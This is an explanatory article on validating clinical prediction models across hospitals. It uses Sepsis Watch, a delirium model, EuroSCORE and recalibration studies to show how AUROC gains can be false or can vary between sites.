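An average over many hospitals can hide large differences between them. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. They report a 95% prediction interval for each performance measure, which is the range in which a new cohort's result would probably fall.

| | Average | 95% prediction interval |
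|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed / expected deaths | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

A hospital that adopted this model might have seen fewer than a quarter of the predicted deaths, or nearly twice as many.

For a targeted cohort, the most useful design measures the gain separately at each site, so that every hospital serves as its own comparison. Suppose five large hospitals find that the AUROC is higher in referred patients by 0.08, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.07. The mean gain is 0.05 and the standard deviation (SD) is 0.029. With k sites, and t taken from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom (2.78 here), the two intervals are

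confidence interval for the mean = mean ± t × SD / √k = 0.01 to 0.09

prediction interval for a new site = mean ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/k) = −0.04 to 0.14

The average gain is clearly above zero, but the model could still do worse in referred patients at a sixth hospital. Reporting only the first interval would mislead that hospital.

Testing at several sites can also expose models that rely on patterns specific to one hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, pain and similar features, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Some of the first drop is expected, because matching on useful predictors stops them from helping to separate the two groups.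 The second drop suggests that the network relied heavily on which scanner took the X-ray and how urgently a doctor had ordered it. A random split of the same hospitals' data would not have revealed this, because both halves share the same scanners.

Calibration tends to vary more between settings than ranking does. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, guidance for studies with several sites, gives the example of a coronary heart disease model that overestimates risk by substantially different amounts across settings.

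### Sepsis Watch in four emergency departments

Duke Health, a university hospital system in North Carolina, developed a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. They used 205,005 visits by 101,584 patients in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites.

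Valan and colleagues call this "little variation", but the error rate at the worst site was about twice that at the best, with about 9% of pairs in the wrong order compared with 4%. Still, Sepsis Watch kept an AUROC above 0.90 at four sites outside its home institution, which is a harder test than most models have passed. It is much less likely to rank patients poorly at a new site than a model with one good result at its home institution.

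The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.177 to 0.252. That corresponds to between three and five false alarms for every true one. But a hospital would use one cut-off, and to estimate the workload it needs the PPV and the number of alerts a day at that cut-off. Daily counts are more useful to a nurse manager than an AUROC. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that in a six-month pilot at Duke, the system identified an average of 14 patients a day who met the criteria for sepsis and 7 at high risk of it.

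### What recalibration can repair

Once the model has passed elsewhere, the hospital should check its probabilities locally and correct them. The simplest correction updates the intercept, which adds a constant to every linear predictor, and a fuller one also updates the slope. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 10% and the hospital observes 15%. If most patients have similar risks, the constant is about 0.46, and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% moves to about 28%. Neither correction normally changes the AUROC, so recalibration can't make a false gain in ranking real, but it can prevent a model that ranks well from leading to bad decisions.

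The best evidence on how often that happens comes from *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, a study funded by the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American research funder. The researchers calculated net benefit in 132 evaluations of published cardiovascular models, with cut-offs at half the average risk in the test cohort, the average itself and twice the average. They called a model harmful at a cut-off if treating everyone or treating no one would have been better than using it.

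| Correction | Harmless at all three cut-offs |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 132 (17%) |
| Intercept only | 53 of 132 (40%) |
| Intercept and slope | 87 of 132 (66%) |
| All weights re-estimated | no further improvement |

Correcting the intercept alone removed the harm in every evaluation at the cut-off equal to the average risk, but did much less at half and twice that risk. This is because a model helps most when the decision is close. If the average patient is right at the cut-off, even a mediocre model moves some patients to the correct side. When the average patient is far from it, treating everyone or no one is already a good policy, and a model with extreme predictions mostly creates mistakes. Among 62 evaluations of models for preventing cardiovascular disease, 5 were harmful at the average risk, 41 at half the average and 31 at twice the average.

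This matters for targeting because selection changes the average risk. A cut-off of 10% is twice the average risk in a population where the average is 5%, but half the average in a clinic where it is 20%. The same model could therefore do harm by flagging too many people in the population and too few in the clinic.

A good AUROC made harm less likely but did not rule it out. Half of the evaluations with an AUROC of at least 0.7 were harmless at all three cut-offs, compared with 9% of the others. The test cohorts were clinical trials that happened to be available, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary hospitals, but I see no reason to expect uncorrected models to be safe there.

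*Validation of prediction models* helps to explain why changing the intercept alone can improve predictions so much. In patients hospitalised with heart failure, the effects of the predictors hardly varied between hospitals or periods, but the baseline risk varied substantially. Changing the intercept corrects for that difference in baseline risk. The hospital should then check the corrected model on later patients, because a correction looks better than it is when tested on the patients whose data were used to make it.

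### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the model scores patients as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends doing this after testing on old records and before use at the bedside, to check accuracy, data quality and workflow without affecting care.

A model can look more accurate on old records than it would be in use, because the records can include information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction. A laboratory result may be recorded under the time the blood was drawn, although doctors saw it two hours later. Diagnosis codes may be added only after discharge. A silent run on live data removes this advantage because the model gets only the information that exists at that moment. It also shows the hospital how many alerts a day its staff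 would face.

A silent run is the last chance to measure accuracy before alerts change what staff do. It should therefore include a confirming test for a random sample of unflagged patients and last until there are enough cases. Mount Sinai's delirium service recorded 519 admissions with delirium in 13 months, so 100 cases would take about 11 weeks there. A clinic with 40 cases a year would need two and a half years.

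### A delirium model that seemed to improve after launch

Live tests of delirium models are rare. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* covers 29 studies, 24 of which report AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.97 from internal testing. Friedman and colleagues knew of only four earlier publications that tested a machine-learning model for delirium in live practice, and three of them tested the same model.

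Their own model uses laboratory results, vital signs and the text of clinical notes. It scores inpatients aged 60 or over outside intensive care every day, and a specialist team uses the scores to decide whom to assess first. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a later *JAMA Network Open* study that ran the model live, without retraining, at a second hospital in the same health system.

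| | First hospital, test data | First hospital, live | Second hospital, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 4,638 | 19,615 | 9,020 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| PPV | 14% | 19% | 26% |
| False alarms per true case | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Models usually do worse after launch, but this one improved from 0.82 to 0.94. The study probably counted the roughly 16,600 unassessed admissions as free of delirium, which may explain the rise. The published sensitivity of 83%, specificity of 90% and PPV of 19% are consistent only if about 540 of the 19,615 live admissions counted as delirium. That is close to the 519 admissions in which the team found delirium, out of the 3,031 it assessed over the same 13 months.

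If so, the AUROC is too high, because the scores influenced who got an assessment. The model flagged about 2,200 admissions (five or six a day) and missed 88 of the recorded cases. An unflagged patient with delirium whom nobody assessed would have counted as a correct negative. In the test data, where every patient had an assessment, about 2% of unflagged patients had delirium. At the same rate, the 17,400 unflagged live admissions would include about 350 missed cases instead of 88, and sensitivity would be about 55% instead of 83%.

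The mix of patients probably contributed too. The model flagged about a quarter of patients in the test data and 11% in live use, so the live group contained far more low-risk patients, who are easy to rank.

The team assessed at least 800 admissions that the model had not flagged. If it had chosen them at random, it could have used the same number of assessments to estimate how many cases the model missed.

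The second hospital's AUROC of 0.91 is encouraging, but it may have the same flaw if the researchers counted unassessed patients in the same way. Yesil writes that the result "proves" such models can keep their accuracy across separate facilities, but one more hospital under the same management is too little evidence for that. The higher PPV at the second hospital doesn't mean that the model was more accurate there, because PPV rises by itself when a condition is more common. Before launch, 9.2% of assessments there found delirium, about twice the rate at the first hospital.

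### Did patients benefit?

After launch, the share of assessments that found delirium rose from 4.4% to 17.2% at the first hospital and from 9.2% to 19.6% at the second. Assessing high-risk patients first would produce much of this rise even if the team found no additional cases. The counts are stronger evidence that the model is useful for directing a small team. Over periods of equal length, the first hospital found delirium in 184 admissions before launch and 519 after, while assessing about a quarter fewer admissions.

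The evidence on treatment is much weaker. Friedman and colleagues report that among patients who received benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause delirium, the median daily dose fell from 1.60 mg to 0.93 mg (in diazepam equivalents) after launch. But the median stay also rose from 6.8 to 13.1 days, and the same total dose spread over the longer stay would have lowered the daily figure to about 0.83 mg. The share of patients who received these drugs doubled. The groups before and after launch were five years apart and differed in how ill they were, so the comparison can't show whether the model improved anyone's care. According to Yesil, the study at the second hospital did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

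The evidence for Sepsis Watch has a similar gap. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* says the system improved care, but the compliance figures it quotes are from before the system started. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes the Duke pilot, states that it has no data on clinical or economic impact.

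A randomised trial removes these doubts by creating groups that differ only by chance. Hospitals often randomise whole wards, because a doctor who sees alerts for one patient may treat the next one differently. They can also introduce the system one ward at a time in random order, so that every ward eventually gets it. Either way, the trial tests the model together with the staff's response. A model with a good AUROC can still fail such a trial, as in the emergency trial where doctors almost never changed their plans.

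Showing that a model helps *more* in a targeted group is harder still. Suppose half of a trial's patients are in the targeted group. The estimated effect in each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two halves has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect itself. Most hospitals can't run a trial that large alone. A more practical trial compares two policies, such as alerts for everyone and alerts only for the targeted group, and counts deaths or complications in the whole population.

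### Monitoring when doctors act on the alerts

A model's accuracy can change after launch even if the model itself doesn't. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. The AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate.

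A model that triggers treatment is harder to test because the treatment can prevent the outcomes the model predicts. For example, a model might flag 100 of 1,000 patients, and treatment after an alert might prevent half of the outcomes among them.

| | Silent run | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with the outcome | 40 / 100 | 20 / 100 |
| Unflagged patients with the outcome | 20 / 900 | 20 / 900 |
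| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| AUROC (flagged or not) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Observed / expected cases | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Every measure is worse, although the model is the same and 20 people avoided the outcome. As in the Danish records, patients whose outcomes were prevented look like false alarms. If treatment prevented every outcome among flagged patients, the PPV would be zero. If staff respond more vigorously in the targeted group, the model may appear to lose its advantage there, even though it helps those patients most.

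Retraining on these data can undo the benefit. The updated model would estimate the flagged patients' risk at 20%, which is below the 30% cut-off, so it would no longer flag them and the 20 prevented outcomes would return. Anyone who updates Sepsis Watch will have to deal with this feedback, according to the account of the Duke pilot.

Alerts that trigger a test, like the flags at Mount Sinai, have the opposite effect. Before interpreting a change in accuracy after launch, a hospital should therefore work out whether its alerts mainly prevent the outcome or mainly help staff find it.

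The hospital can still easily monitor the number of alerts, missing data, the average predicted risk and how often staff respond. A sudden change in any of these may point to a broken data feed or a new kind of patient. To measure accuracy, the hospital can withhold a random share of alerts. In the example, about 92 withheld alerts would give the untreated PPV to within 10 percentage points. But about 37 of those patients would have the outcome, and alerts could have prevented it in 18 of them. Withholding alerts is hard to justify once a trial has shown that they work, but much easier before then, which is another reason not to cut the silent run short.

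### One external test or repeated local ones?

Researchers disagree about which of these checks should decide whether a hospital uses a model. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, want to replace external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital repeatedly tests the model on its own patients. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a journal letter with the same proposal, points out that studies of deployed models are rare, so external validation "ends up being the de facto test" before launch.

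The PCORI-funded review supports their premise. Researchers had tested one version of EuroSCORE 94 times, and its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.90, so any one result was a poor guide to the next. Van Calster and colleagues also object when journals require a single external validation in the paper that introduces a model, because authors may report whichever setting gave a good result. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the current Epic Sepsis Model locally.

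The case for external validation is that local data are often too few and too uniform. The clinic with 40 cases a year can't detect a modest loss of accuracy before its patients or equipment change. The hip fracture network would also pass a local test for as long as the hospital kept the same scanners and ordering habits. And a hospital has to choose a model before it can test one on live patients. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 review, calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond its original setting, but adds that researchers must repeat it as populations and care change.

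The two sides are partly answering different questions. An external study with many sites estimates how well a model performs in hospitals generally and how much its performance varies between them, while a local test estimates how well it performs in one hospital. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap* sensibly proposes matching the test to the planned use. A model for one institution may need only later data from that institution and a silent run, while a model for many hospitals also needs external validation. Where both kinds of evidence exist, a small clinic can combine them by shrinking its own noisy result towards the average from other sites. The evidence doesn't support treating one external result as permanent approval, particularly in a targeted group whose referral rules may change.

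### What reporting standards and regulators ask

TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting checklist, calls for researchers to report a model's performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups, and to report differences between sites if they examined them. Readers can use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to judge whether the choice of participants could have biased a study's result. They can also use it to judge whether those participants match the people for whom they want to use the model, since even an unbiased study may have included different kinds of patients.

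Some evidence suggests that risk-of-bias judgements predict how well models perform in later tests. The PCORI-funded review applied a short version of the original PROBAST to 556 cardiovascular models and rated 95% at high risk of bias. In later tests, the high-risk models' AUROC margin over 0.5 shrank by a median of 12%, compared with 0.9% for the low-risk models, though only 20 models were in the low-risk group.

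The law mostly requires makers to provide information. In the United States, the federal health department's HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, requires makers of certified health-record software to disclose the intended patients, unsuitable uses, and details of validation and fairness for the predictive tools they supply. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires test data for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Instructions must also describe performance in specific groups where appropriate. These requirements were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Both sets of rules are under revision, so a hospital should check which version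 applies when it buys a model.

Representative data and subgroup results are useful, but a table of AUROCs by subgroup can't show why the AUROC is higher in one subgroup than in another. Finding the reason requires testing each possible cause.

### Which test exposes which cause

| Cause of the higher score | Test that exposes it | Sign of a false gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wider spread of risk in the targeted group | Model-based c-statistic in the same patients | The observed AUROC is no higher than the model-based value |
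| Higher prevalence, which raises PPV and net benefit | Comparison with flagging everyone and flagging no one | The model adds nothing to the better default |
| A different cut-off in each group | One cut-off, fixed in advance | The gap in sensitivity or PPV shrinks |
| Obvious cases and healthy controls | Consecutive eligible patients | AUROC falls when borderline patients are included |
| Confirming tests mainly for flagged patients | Confirming tests for a random sample of unflagged patients | Missed cases appear and sensitivity falls |
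| More complete diagnosis in the targeted group | The same outcome checks in both groups | The gap shrinks when both get equal checks |
| A shorter horizon or a later starting point | The same horizon and an equivalent starting point | The gap shrinks when the timing matches |
| Information that arrives after the prediction | Silent run on live data | AUROC falls below its value in old records |
| Chance, or a search through many subgroups | New patients, with the subgroup named in advance and enough cases | The gain shrinks towards zero |
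| One hospital's equipment or habits | Several hospitals, with a prediction interval | The gain appears at only some sites |
| Alerts that prompt extra testing | Silent run, or randomly withheld alerts | Flagged patients have more recorded cases only when staff see the alerts |
| Other changes in care since launch | Randomised trial | Outcomes improve equally without the model |
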